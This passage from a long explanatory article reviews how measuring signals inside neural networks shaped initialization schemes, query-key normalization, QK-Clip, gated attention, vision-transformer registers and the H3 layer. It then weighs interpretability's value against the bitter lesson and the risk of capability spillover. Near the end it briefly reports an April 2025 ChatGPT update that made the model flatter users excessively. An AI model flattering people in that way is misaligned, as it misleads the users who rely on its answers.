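*Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) later criticized what LSUV measures, pointing out that a network can meet the variance condition and still have a "degenerate" C map. The C map describes how a layer changes the similarity between two inputs. If it is degenerate, the similarity of two signals after many layers hardly depends on how similar the original images were, even though each signal has the right size.

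### A theory of how far signals travel

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, had developed a theory of this effect for wide, fully connected networks with random weights. They considered two different inputs and calculated how the correlation between their signals changes from layer to layer. The weights have variance σ_w²/n, where n is the width of the layer, and the biases have their own variance. The important quantity is

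χ = σ_w² · E[F′(s)²]

where E averages over the total inputs s. Each backward step multiplies the gradient's variance by χ, which is also the mean squared singular value of the layer's Jacobian. If χ is below 1, any two inputs become more alike until the network can't tell them apart, and gradients vanish. If χ is above 1, even similar inputs become different and gradients explode. For tanh units without biases, the boundary χ = 1 corresponds to σ_w² = 1, which is Glorot and Bengio's forward condition.

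The theory also gives a depth scale ξ, the number of layers over which information about the similarity of two inputs fades by a factor of e (about 2.7). When χ is below 1, ξ = −1/ln χ, so χ = 0.9 gives a depth scale of about 9.5 layers. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks with 10 to 300 layers and found that the networks could learn up to a depth of about 6ξ, or 57 layers in this example. The limit did not obviously depend on the dataset, the length of training or the optimizer. The factor of six came from the experiments, and the researchers could not explain it.

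They used dropout to test whether gradient size or the similarity of signals limits trainable depth. Near the boundary, dropout keeps gradient size stable but disturbs the correlations between inputs. Dropping only 1% of the units limited trainable depth to about 100 layers, as the theory of correlations had predicted. Healthy gradient norms are therefore not enough to make a deep network trainable. This is a reason to interpret He and colleagues' check of their plain networks narrowly.

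The theory did not cover convolutional networks or the ReLU, whose output has no upper limit. In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) extended it to convolutional networks with tanh units. They first used orthogonal filters whose weights had the same variance at every position. With these filters, even very deep networks could fit the training images perfectly, but their test accuracy fell with depth. The calculation suggested that accuracy fell because only signals with little spatial detail survive many layers of such filters.

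Xiao and colleagues therefore placed an orthogonal matrix at the centre of each filter and set all its other weights to 0. At the start of training, each layer mixes the feature maps without blurring them. Starting from these weights, they trained a 10,000-layer network without shortcuts or batch normalization. It learned in about as many epochs as a 1,250-layer network.

### Trainable depth and accuracy

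None of this depth made the networks more accurate. The table compares test accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Layers | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, near χ = 1 (Schoenholz and colleagues) | 10 to 300 | 55 |
| Plain tanh, full-size feature maps (Xiao and colleagues) | 50 | 89.90 |
| Plain tanh, reduced feature maps (Xiao and colleagues) | 10,000 | 82 |
| Maxout with LSUV (Mishkin and Matas) | 17 | 93.94 |
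| Residual (He and colleagues) | 110 | 93.57 |
| Residual (He and colleagues) | 1,202 | 92.07 |

Xiao and colleagues shrank the feature maps early in the 10,000-layer network to save computation, which lowered its accuracy. They also left out common aids to training. Mishkin and Matas, by contrast, trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the images, as did He and colleagues. Such augmentation raised the accuracy of Santurkar and colleagues' normalized network from 83% to 92%. The gap between plain and residual networks in the table may therefore be due as much to the training data as to the design.

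Comparisons within a single study are more reliable. The 1,202-layer network that He and colleagues trained had a training error below 0.1% but did worse on test images than their 110-layer network, which they attributed to overfitting. Xiao and colleagues found that the test accuracy of plain networks stopped improving somewhere between tens and hundreds of layers. They inferred that shortcuts and batch normalization probably help a network find solutions that work on new images, as well as making training possible. On MNIST, their 10,000-layer network reached 99% accuracy and the networks of Schoenholz and colleagues reached 98%, about the same as Glorot and Bengio's five-layer networks.

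### Residual networks without normalization

He and colleagues had used shortcuts and batch normalization together, so their results do not show whether a residual network needs both. Zhang and colleagues showed that shortcuts alone make the usual starting weights less suitable. With He initialization, the output of F has about the same variance as its input x, so adding the two doubles the variance:

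Var[x + F(x)] ≈ 2 Var[x]

A 110-layer residual network has 54 blocks, so by this calculation the variance would grow by a factor of 2⁵⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁶. Batch normalization prevents this by fixing the size of what each block adds at the start of training.

Fixup, their alternative, achieves the same control through the starting weights. They aimed to make the first gradient steps change the network's output by the same amount at any depth. Because all the blocks push the output in similar directions, each of L blocks should contribute only 1/L of the change. For blocks with m layers, this leads to multiplying the standard starting weights inside the blocks by

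L^(−1/(2m−2))

With 54 blocks of two layers, the factor is 1/√54, or about 0.14. Fixup also initializes the last layer of each block to 0, so that the blocks at first pass their input through unchanged. It adds a few scalar biases and multipliers as well. Zhang and colleagues derived the main rule by calculation, without measured activations.

Zhang and colleagues tested Fixup on CIFAR-10 at the learning rate normally used with batch normalization. After one epoch, Fixup matched the accuracy of batch normalization even with 10,000 layers, whereas LSUV could not train networks of more than 100 layers at that rate. They stopped after one epoch because of the computation involved, so the test does not measure the final accuracy of such deep networks. When they fully trained a 110-layer network, Fixup's test error was 7% lower in relative terms than that of standard initialization. It was still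 higher than with batch normalization, probably because normalization also reduces overfitting. On ImageNet, Fixup matched a well-tuned network with batch normalization once they added other protection against overfitting.

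## The same kinds of inspection in transformers

Most of the largest models of the 2020s are transformers, which keep residual connections and normalization but replace convolution with a mechanism called attention. Some now have more than a trillion parameters (weights and biases). Researchers have continued to measure the signals inside these networks and change the design in response.

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are short pieces of text or small patches of an image. Each attention layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every token. The layer takes the dot product of a token's query with the key of every token that the first token can attend to, and a softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output for the token is the weighted average of the values.

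The score between tokens i and j is

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

where q_i is the query, k_j the key and d the number of entries in each. A layer runs many such calculations in parallel, each with its own weight matrices, and each of them is an attention head.

### Scores that grow until training fails

Before *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023), the largest dense vision transformer had 4 billion parameters. In that work, models with around 8 billion parameters diverged after a few thousand training steps. The attention scores had become extremely large, so the softmax gave almost all the weight to a single token.

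The softmax in attention can saturate just as a sigmoid unit can. With only two tokens to choose from, it is a sigmoid of the difference between their scores. Its slope is 0.25 when the scores are equal and about 0.00005 when they differ by 10. Saturation alone would stall learning rather than make the error diverge, but large keys and queries also amplify whatever gradient still gets through the softmax. For example, the derivative of a score with respect to the query is k_j/√d, which grows with the size of the key.

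Dehghani and colleagues normalized every query and key before taking the dot product, a remedy they credit to Gilmer and colleagues. This method divides each vector by the root mean square of its own entries and then applies a learned scale, whereas batch normalization standardizes a unit over many examples. Ignoring the learned scale, every query and key then has length √d, and no score can exceed √d. The 22-billion-parameter model has 128 entries per head, so its limit is about 11. Without normalization there is no limit, and doubling the query and key weights quadruples the scores.

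The researchers added the normalization to stabilize training, based on a signal statistic. To isolate its effect, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without it, and only the normalized model avoided divergence. Any gain in accuracy came indirectly, because the normalization made a larger model trainable. On ImageNet, a simple classifier trained on the larger model's features reached 89.51%, compared with 89.26% for the 4-billion-parameter model. The difference was larger on ObjectNet, a harder set of photographs, where the scores were 74.30% and 71.54%.

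*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) examined the same growth in smaller models, where experiments need less computation. A model with 1.2 billion parameters could train at a learning rate of 0.3 when its queries and keys were normalized. The peak rate for the 22-billion-parameter model was 0.001, but the two training set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison.

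Moonshot AI met the problem again while developing a language model with 1.04 trillion parameters, described in its technical report *Kimi K2* (2025). The model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its sub-networks, or experts, for each token. The company trained it with the optimizer Muon. In its earlier tests, models trained with Muon had learned more from the same amount of text than models trained with the widely used AdamW. But scores exploded more often with Muon. In a test model with 53 billion parameters, the largest score soon passed 1,000.

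According to the report, query-key normalization would not work in this model. Kimi K2 uses multi-head latent attention, which saves memory by storing a compressed vector for each token and never computes the full keys when it generates text. Moonshot therefore shrank the weights instead. After each update, the procedure takes the largest score S_max that a head produced and compares it with a threshold τ of 100. If S_max is larger, it computes

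γ = τ / S_max

and multiplies the head's query weights and key weights by √γ each. For example, a head with a largest score of 400 has γ = 0.25, so both sets of weights halve and the same inputs would now give a score of 100. (All heads share the part of the key that encodes position, so there the procedure leaves the key alone and multiplies the query weights by the full γ.) The method, called QK-Clip, resembles the cap that Zeiler and Fergus put on oversized filters, except that a measured activation triggers it.

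Moonshot found from its measurements that only a few heads had exploding scores, so it clipped each head separately to disturb training as little as possible. In the main run, the largest score rose quickly to the cap of 100, stayed there, and settled into a lower range after about 30% of the steps. The model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, a sudden jump in the training error.

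This is weaker evidence than the 2023 comparison. The runs with and without clipping used models of very different sizes, and the report says that scores above 1,000 usually cause instability but doesn't say that the test run failed. Moonshot also reports experiments in which clipping did not hurt performance, but these don't show that clipping is necessary.

Large scores don't always indicate trouble. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished and working language model, already reaches scores of about 4,800, with 26 to 28 of its heads exceeding Moonshot's threshold of 100. Further training with Muon or AdamW changed the largest score by no more than 1%, so clipping was unnecessary. But this was fine-tuning, which changed the size of the query and key weights by less than 0.05%, so it doesn't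 show what happens when a model trains from random weights.

### Attention that piles up on the first token

The heads with very large scores in Qwen2.5 are attention sinks, which means they direct most of their attention to a token that carries little relevant information. In language models, this is usually the first token of the text. A common explanation is that the softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head still has to put its attention somewhere when no token is relevant.

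Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, measured how much attention goes there. In a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average, and 83% in one layer. They then multiplied the output of each head by a gate:

o′ = o · sigmoid(W_g x)

Here o is the head's output, x holds the activations of the current token, and training adjusts W_g along with the other weights. When the gate is close to 0, the head contributes almost nothing, whatever it attends to. With the gates, the first token's share of attention fell to 4.8%.

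The researchers began by noticing that an earlier design, which used gates to choose between experts inside the attention layer, kept much of its advantage when only one expert was left and the gate had nothing to choose between. They compared more than 30 variants to find out why, and measured the sinks as part of the explanation. Bondarenko and colleagues had already used gates in 2023 to reduce extreme attention and outsized activations, but their goal was to store activations with fewer bits.

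The table gives the main variants. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 6 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

| Variant | Average gate value | Attention on first token (%) | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 46.7 | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| One gate per entry of each head's output | 0.116 | 4.8 | 94 | 5.761 |
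| One gate per head | 0.172 | 7.3 | 98 | 5.792 |
| Same gates for all heads | 0.271 | 30.1 | 286 | 5.801 |
| Gates on the values instead of the output | 0.221 | 29.7 | 125 | 5.820 |
| Learned gates that ignore the input | 0.335 | 36.4 | 471 | 5.917 |
| Gates restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 45.1 | 892 | 5.900 |

These ablations separate the gate's effect from the effect of adding parameters. The best variant adds 201 million parameters, but adding the same number as extra query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953, and adding 400 million as extra experts lowered it only to 5.964. A single gate per head adds just 1.6 million parameters and does nearly as well as the best variant.

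The results also suggest that removing the attention sink was not the main reason for the better predictions. Gates restricted to between 0.5 and 1, which can never switch a head off, left the sink almost intact but still gave nearly half of the full improvement in perplexity. Gates shared by all heads gave about 85% of the full improvement, with 30.1% of attention still on the first token.

Qiu and colleagues offer another explanation for part of the gain. Without a gate, a head multiplies the token's activations by the value matrix and then by an output matrix, with nothing non-linear in between. The two matrices are therefore equivalent to one, just as a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single layer. Anything non-linear between them should help. Normalizing each head's output, with no gate and almost no new parameters, lowered perplexity to 5.847, about two-thirds of the improvement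 from gating. A gate placed after the output matrix made almost no difference.

The gates improved stability too. In a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, training on a trillion tokens diverged at a learning rate of 0.008 without gates and worked with them. The researchers narrowed other layers of the gated model to keep the number of parameters equal. The benefit of the higher rate itself was small, however:

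| Model | Learning rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No gates | 0.0053 | 7.363 |
| No gates | 0.008 | Diverged |
| Gates | 0.0053 | 7.101 |
| Gates | 0.008 | 7.078 |

The sinks seem to matter most when a model handles longer texts than it was trained on. On RULER, a benchmark of long-text tasks, models trained to read 32,000 tokens scored 79.50 without gates and 79.77 with them at that length. When the researchers extended both models to 128,000 tokens by changing how the models encode position, the scores were 31.65 without gates and 58.82 with them. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a model with sinks depends on a pattern of attention scores that the extension disturbs, but say they have no rigorous theory of this.

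The aim here was to improve accuracy as well as stability, and the evidence combines signal statistics with an explanation of what the sink does for an attention head. The statistics were clear and the gate worked, but the link between them is less certain, as with batch normalization.

### Outsized activations in vision transformers

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reported something similar in image models. DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, did well on most tasks but poorly with LOST, a method that finds objects in photographs using a network's features. When the researchers looked at DINOv2's attention maps, they saw bright spots scattered over plain backgrounds. They found the same spots in models trained with labels or captions, but not in DINOv2's predecessor.

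They then quantified what they had seen by measuring the norm (length) of each token's activation vector at the output. Most tokens had a norm below 100. About 2% had a norm above 150, and these outliers' norms were typically around ten times as large as the rest. In a 40-layer model, the outliers emerged around layer 15, and only after a third of training. Only the three largest of six model sizes had them.

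Next, Darcet and colleagues tested what information the outliers held. They trained simple linear models to recover facts from a single token:

| What the linear model had to recover | Ordinary token | Outlier token |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch (accuracy, %) | 41.7 | 22.8 |
| Pixels of the patch (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Type of aircraft in the whole image (accuracy, %) | 17.1 | 79.1 |
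| ImageNet class of the whole image (accuracy, %) | 65.8 | 69.0 |

The outliers held less information about their own patch and more about the whole image. They also occurred on patches that closely resembled their neighbours. The researchers inferred that large networks learn to recognize redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image.

If so, the network needed storage space that did not cost it any patches. Darcet and colleagues added a few blank tokens, called registers, to the input and discarded them at the output. They trained three kinds of model with and without registers. In each cell of the next table, the figure without registers comes first:

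| Training method | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation score | Object discovery score, VOC 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III (labels) | 84.7, 84.7 | 38.9, 39.1 | 11.7, 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP (captions) | 78.2, 78.1 | 26.6, 26.7 | 38.8, 37.1 |
| DINOv2 (no labels) | 84.3, 84.8 | 46.6, 47.9 | 35.3, 55.4 |

The outliers disappeared from all three models. Classification and segmentation (assigning a class to every pixel) barely changed, except for small gains in DINOv2. Object discovery improved greatly in two of the models but became slightly worse in OpenCLIP, so the outliers had not always been limiting it. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, but the researchers used four.

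The registers were meant partly to improve accuracy and partly to produce cleaner maps for other methods to use. Because the training method was otherwise the same, the comparison isolates the effect of the registers. The result supports the storage explanation but doesn't prove it, since blank tokens might also help by harmlessly absorbing surplus attention, as the first token does in a language model. Darcet and colleagues started from a picture, then measured a signal statistic, and finally explained what particular tokens do, which makes this the closest modern parallel to the ZFNet case. It is better documented than that case because they counted the outliers and changed only one thing.

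Later researchers have questioned the remedy more than the observation. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) looked for the individual neurons that create the outliers and edited their activations to imitate registers. This works on a finished model, so it avoids training a new one. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) reassesses the need for registers across several architectures. It defines outliers as the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model, so every model has some. Deciding whether they resemble the outliers of 2023 therefore requires other evidence, such as how similar these tokens are to one another or to their surroundings.

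### Induction heads and the H3 model

The fourth case depends on an explanation of what induction heads do. These are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in a text and A appears again, the head uses the earlier occurrence to raise the probability of B. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new pattern from its input without any change to its weights.

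Later experiments support a version of this claim. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested small language models that had to learn artificial token sequences from the input. When all the induction heads were switched off, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) explains how an induction head forms in a simplified two-layer transformer. It proves that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights, and finds that only three of these dimensions account for the head's emergence. The time the head takes to emerge grows with the square of the input's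 length.

The finding influenced a different type of network soon after its publication, and Potts cites this as a case of interpretability improving models in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). A state-space model reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a summary of fixed size, the state x, which it updates by a linear rule:

x_i = A x_(i−1) + B u_i

where u_i is the current input and A and B are learned matrices. Attention compares every token with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length, while that of a state-space model grows almost in proportion. In 2022, however, such models were clearly worse at predicting text.

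Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, looked for the missing ability with two artificial tasks. In the induction-head task, the model sees a special token followed by another token, and must name that other token when the special one reappears at the end. Associative recall has several pairs to remember. After "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", for example, the answer is 2. The table compares two-layer models on these tasks, in per cent correct, with 12-layer models on ordinary web text:

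| Model | Induction-head task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 5.0 | 25.0 | – | – |
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 | – |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models could not remember which token had followed a particular event or compare tokens that were far apart. They built a new layer, H3, to do both:

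output = Q × SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) × V)

Q, K and V are computed from the input much as in attention, and the multiplication is entry by entry. SSM_shift is a state-space model that holds the last few tokens, and SSM_diag is a state-space model that can hold information over the whole sequence. In the example, when the 2 arrives, SSM_shift supplies the preceding "a", and the product passes the 2 to SSM_diag, which stores it. When "a" returns at the end, multiplying by Q outputs the stored 2.

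H3 closed most of the gap to the transformer on real text. The aim was mainly to reduce computation, and a hybrid of H3 with two attention layers generated text 2.4 times faster than a transformer. But it is unclear from these results how much the diagnosis helped. Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both artificial tasks but better on real text, so the tasks are at best a rough guide to performance on real text. Once both networks had two attention layers, H3's advantage over Gated State Spaces shrank from 3.0 points of perplexity to 0.2, so a little ordinary attention could provide most of the benefit of H3's special design.

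The type of evidence also differs from that in the other cases. Fu and colleagues tested the outputs of small models, while the inspection of network internals had been done earlier, on transformers. They used the account of induction heads to decide which ability to test for, but the architecture came from several sources, including linear attention, an existing simplification of attention that they say inspired the layer's form.

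### Which fixes are in use in 2026

Query-key normalization and gated attention are both in current use, sometimes in the same model. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model (unrelated to Kimi K2) that normalizes queries and keys for stability. It also has a separate output gate for each head, which its designers say adds non-linearity, reduces attention sinks and improves the training error. They apply both to multi-head latent attention, so query-key normalization can evidently be used with that design, although Moonshot had considered the two incompatible.

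Moonshot itself adopted gates in Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model whose weights it released in July 2026. According to SemiAnalysis, the model's published configuration enables the output gate. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, also reports gated attention in Meta's Muse Glimmer. By October 2026, *MuonGS* (2026) included gated attention as an ordinary part of a "modern" test model for comparing optimizers.

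It is less clear whether Moonshot still clips attention scores. *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of the K3 report, describes a version of Muon that treats each head separately. It doesn't mention QK-Clip, but the summary may have left it out.

The H3 layer has given way to newer designs. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey, identifies time invariance as the main limitation that remained, meaning that the update rule does not depend on the token. The practice of mixing a few attention layers with layers that need less computation has lasted longer. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that attention layers make up 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers and exactly a quarter of those in Qwen3-Next and the Qwen3.5 family. Raschka notes that K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, keeps K3's other 69 layers and replaces the 24 attention layers with gated sparse attention,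 in which each token attends to at most 2,048 selected positions.

Network designers also still control signal size, sometimes with methods that none of the four cases used. According to arxiviq, the expert layers of Kimi K3 use a new activation function whose output stays between -100 and 100, because activations tend to explode in very large mixture-of-experts models. The model's designers deliberately reintroduced saturation, which the ReLU had removed for positive inputs about fifteen years earlier.

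## What the cases are said to prove about understanding and progress

Zeiler and Fergus presented their redesign of AlexNet as support for the general claim that, without a clear understanding of how and why convolutional networks work, "the development of better models is reduced to trial-and-error". Researchers still cite their work when they debate whether studying the inside of a network leads to better AI systems, and whether publishing such studies is wise.

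The claim leaves out a third possibility, which is to reason from a network's design without looking inside a trained one. Kaiming He and colleagues derived their factor of two from the shape of the ReLU, and residual connections came from a thought experiment. In both cases, understanding that didn't come from inspection replaced some trial and error. So Zeiler and Fergus could be right about the value of understanding even if inspection supplies only a small part of it.

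### Potts's defence of interpretability

Interpretability is the current name for research into how neural networks process information and why they produce particular outputs. Potts defended it in an August 2025 discussion paper for a meeting organized by the AI developer Anthropic and Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools. One complaint he answers is that the field has not improved AI models.

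He calls the work of Zeiler and Fergus a clear counterexample because they invented a way to trace activations back to the image and used it to find a state-of-the-art classifier. Zeiler and Fergus did claim the best published result on the 2012 ImageNet data, but they noted in a footnote that entries in the 2013 competition had already beaten it. His other examples include registers in vision transformers and the H3 layer.

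Potts also makes the much broader argument that all major innovations derive from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. He credits the study of attention sinks and outlier values with many fundamental improvements. He concedes that such analysis is often informal and mixed with intuition and experiment, but still counts it as interpretability.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument on the other side in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation have been the most effective by a large margin. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, but most researchers work as if they will always have the same amount. They therefore build their own knowledge into their systems to get a quick improvement, and within a few years someone with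 a more general method and far more computation overtakes them. Sutton also argued that the contents of minds are too complex to build in by hand, so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects or symmetries and build in only the methods that can discover such things.

The passages on computation and on minds don't mention interpretability, but others have applied the argument to it. Potts responds to a version he often hears, that if a proposal based on interpretability is a highly customized design, scaling will eventually outperform it.

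Potts denies that such proposals have to be customized. His example is positional encoding, which is how a transformer tracks word order. Attention compares tokens by their content, so the model needs a separate signal for each token's position. Early transformers used absolute encodings, which assign a vector to each position in the text. A model trained on 1,000 tokens may then have no useful vector for position 1,001. Many later methods represent the distance between two tokens instead. According to Potts, researchers found the better methods by studying transformers and their learned representations, and these methods helped make today's very long inputs possible, when scaling up absolute encodings would not have been enough.

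The example shows that a design change can help a model use more data and computation, but it is weaker evidence that inspection led to the change. Potts names no particular study, and anyone who gave a model longer texts and saw its error rise could have found the limitation without looking inside the model.

Several of the older cases support him better. The Xavier and He rules contain no knowledge of digits, dogs or photographs. They set the scale of the initial weights so that gradient descent works in larger networks. Extra computation is of little use until gradient descent works. For example, the 30-layer network that started with Xavier weights never learned.

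There is similar evidence from reinforcement learning. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* describes a study of actor-critic algorithms, which train one network to choose actions and another to judge them. In that study, general methods for stabilizing gradient-based learning did much better than improvements designed specifically for reinforcement learning. The study's title presents this as a case of the bitter lesson, so at least some researchers count control of a network's signals among the general methods that Sutton favours.

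H3 is closer to what he warned against, because its designers built in components for a particular kind of recall. Newer designs have replaced it, although people designed those by hand too. ZFNet's first layer is in between, since 7-pixel filters and a stride of 2 suit photographs of a certain size.

A more modest objection is that improvements from inspection may last but are small compared with those from data and computation. Image recognition results seem to support this, since AlexNet's lead over the runner-up in 2012 was about six times the gain from the ZFNet redesign.

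Such comparisons only work when the contributions can be added up. Query-key normalization allowed an 8-billion-parameter model to finish training, and without it the computation would have been wasted. If a result requires both a large computer and a stable design, it makes no sense to credit one of them with 90% of it.

DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts the bitter lesson that scale combined with general methods keeps winning, but asks for which problems this holds. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability can follow the lesson too, by using methods that find structure in a network without human preconceptions and improve with more computation. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The cases from the 2010s can't settle the matter, because people found the faults in those networks by reading plots and pictures themselves.

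### Why publishing could have a cost

Potts wants interpretability researchers to improve models in more concrete ways. Some researchers who worry about the dangers of powerful AI see such improvements as a drawback. They study networks to make AI safer, for example by detecting whether a model is deceiving its users, and they don't want to help developers build more capable systems before anyone can control them. Capability spillover occurs when such research unintentionally helps make AI more capable.

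Spillover can happen in several ways. A measurement may lead directly to a better design, as with query-key normalization. An account of how one network works may suggest what to build into another, as the work on induction heads did for H3. Inspection may also reduce the number of designs researchers have to try, which could save a lot of time when each trial takes days, as it did for ZFNet.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post on an online AI safety forum, describes H3 as a real example of this worry, which had until then been mostly theoretical. It also mentions Hyena, a successor to H3 whose paper credited research on the mechanisms of transformers. Its author doubted that either design would speed up AI development much, but took the risks of publishing more seriously as a result. The author remained undecided because publishing is also one of the main ways science advances.

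A commenter on the post replied that researchers had credited interpretability for advances before, but that as far as they knew, none of these had contributed to state-of-the-art models. The commenter attributed this to the bitter lesson, which they thought applied to almost every attempt to add structure to neural networks. Sceptics use this argument to dismiss interpretability, but here it is reassuring to people who fear that interpretability works too well.

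When asked for exceptions besides attention, the commenter named residual connections, layer normalization and better positional encodings. Potts uses positional encodings to argue the opposite. By 2026, large language models also used query-key normalization and gated attention, and researchers had measured activations while developing or explaining both. Whether these two belong on the list depends on whether such measurements count as interpretability.

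Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argued that interpretability research may do more harm than good. He expected developers to find it easier to apply to capabilities than to safety, because success is clearly measurable only for capabilities. His example is the logit lens, a technique that reads a language model's provisional prediction from its middle layers. The concrete application he found for it was faster text generation, although safety researchers might hope to use it to monitor a model's reasoning. He concluded that the world is not coordinated enough for public interpretability research. He has since become more optimistic about the field's progress, but still thinks his post had the right priorities.

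Someone else in the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* pointed out that this asymmetry can work in the other direction. One more way to make AI more capable may add little if there are many others, while a single working way to make it safe is extremely valuable if there are hardly any. Open research could then be worthwhile even if developers use most of it to improve capabilities.

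Other participants disagreed about what secrecy would achieve. One argued that a thriving academic field is worth some spillover and that barriers to publishing would damage it. Soares, in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), praised interpretability but insisted that there is a trade-off and reasons to keep some of the work private. He left open which side should prevail. A middle course is to show risky findings first to a small group of trusted people and publish the rest. This requires researchers to recognize a risky finding before they publish it, since they cannot withdraw it afterward.

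Another, more hopeful argument for accepting some spillover is that engineers who understood why their designs worked might predict failures better, and the whole field might come to expect such understanding. Batch normalization is a discouraging precedent, because engineers did not need a correct explanation to use it. It spread rapidly with an explanation that later experiments contradicted.

Two accounts of the same incident show the disagreement over how much interpretability helps safety. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. Potts notes that people noticed the problem from ChatGPT's behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and the model's instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody analysed weights or activations. Potts is optimistic in the long run but says that interpretability has not come close to making AI safer.

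Goodfire treats the incident as a reason to develop better tools. OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that something was wrong, and Goodfire argues that they might have found the cause if they had been able to look inside the model. This is a hope about future tools, whereas Potts describes what happened. If Potts is right, most of the safety benefit to be weighed against any spillover is still in the future.

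### The cases side by side

Both the optimistic and the worried arguments depend on the assumption that inspection caused the improvements credited to it. The table shows the results of the same tests for nine changes in network design.

| Change | Did the observation come first? | Did it determine the change? | Was there another route? | Isolated gain | Did the change last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
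| Xavier initialization | Partly, in earlier work on shrinking gradients | No, algebra did | Yes, advice from 1998 | Large on one of four datasets | Yes, but normalization made it matter less |
| He initialization | Unclear, since the error curve already showed the stall | No, the shape of the ReLU did | Yes, an independent derivation | None at 14 layers, decisive at 30 | Yes, with the same qualification |
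| ZFNet's first layer | Yes | It singled out the layer but not the exact sizes | Probably, by tuning | Not isolated; at most 1.6 points | Partly |
| Batch normalization | Not clearly | No | Yes, normalized inputs in 1998 | 2.3 times fewer training steps | Yes, along with related methods |
| Residual connections | Yes, healthy gradients ruled out one cause | No, a thought experiment did | Only for making deep networks trainable | 3.5 points at 34 layers | Yes |
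| Query-key normalization | Yes | Largely | Clipping, which also uses measured scores | Training no longer diverged | In use in 2026 |
| Gated attention | No | No, a comparison of variants did | Yes, that comparison | About 4% lower perplexity | In use in 2026 |
| Registers | Yes | Largely | Editing neurons, which also requires inspection | Large on one task, in two of three models | Disputed |
| H3 | Yes, in other researchers' work | Partly | Yes, adding two attention layers | 3.0 points of perplexity, or 0.2 with those layers | No |

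Segerie observed that researchers mostly use interpretability to explain phenomena already discovered by other means, and asked whether there were counterexamples. Most cases in the table fit this pattern. Stalled training, diverging training and poor object discovery were all visible before anyone looked inside the network. ZFNet is the best counterexample in the table, because AlexNet had just won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin and its error rate gave no sign of a problem in its first layer.

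Inspection led most directly to a remedy when researchers found that something specific had grown too large, as with query-key normalization and registers. They also compared models with and without each remedy. These two cases are better evidence for the value of inspection than the two famous ones from the early 2010s.

Residual connections and normalization became the most widely used of these changes, but inspection contributed little to their design. Checking gradients in plain networks did help by ruling out one explanation. Readers of a table of successful changes can easily undervalue this use of inspection, because the table doesn't show the work that inspection saved.

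The alternative routes also matter for the publication debate, because keeping a finding secret delays an improvement very little if another group would soon have made it anyway. Sussillo and Abbott derived the factor of two for rectifiers at about the same time as He and colleagues, so secrecy by either group would have achieved almost nothing. For registers and query-key normalization, the known alternatives also depend on looking inside the network, so inspection may have sped up these changes more.

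None of this rules out a much larger effect in future. The commenter who was unimpressed by H3 also noted, in the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, that few advances of any kind last. Each case is therefore weak evidence, and a single important advance based on interpretability could have a very large effect even if the known improvements are modest.

### Inspections that led nowhere

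Researchers who look inside a network and find nothing useful seldom write a paper about it. Nobody knows how many people examined filters or plotted activations in the early 2010s without benefit, so we can't tell from the published cases how often inspection works. A few successful papers mention fruitless inspections in passing, such as when He and colleagues examined their PReLU slopes.

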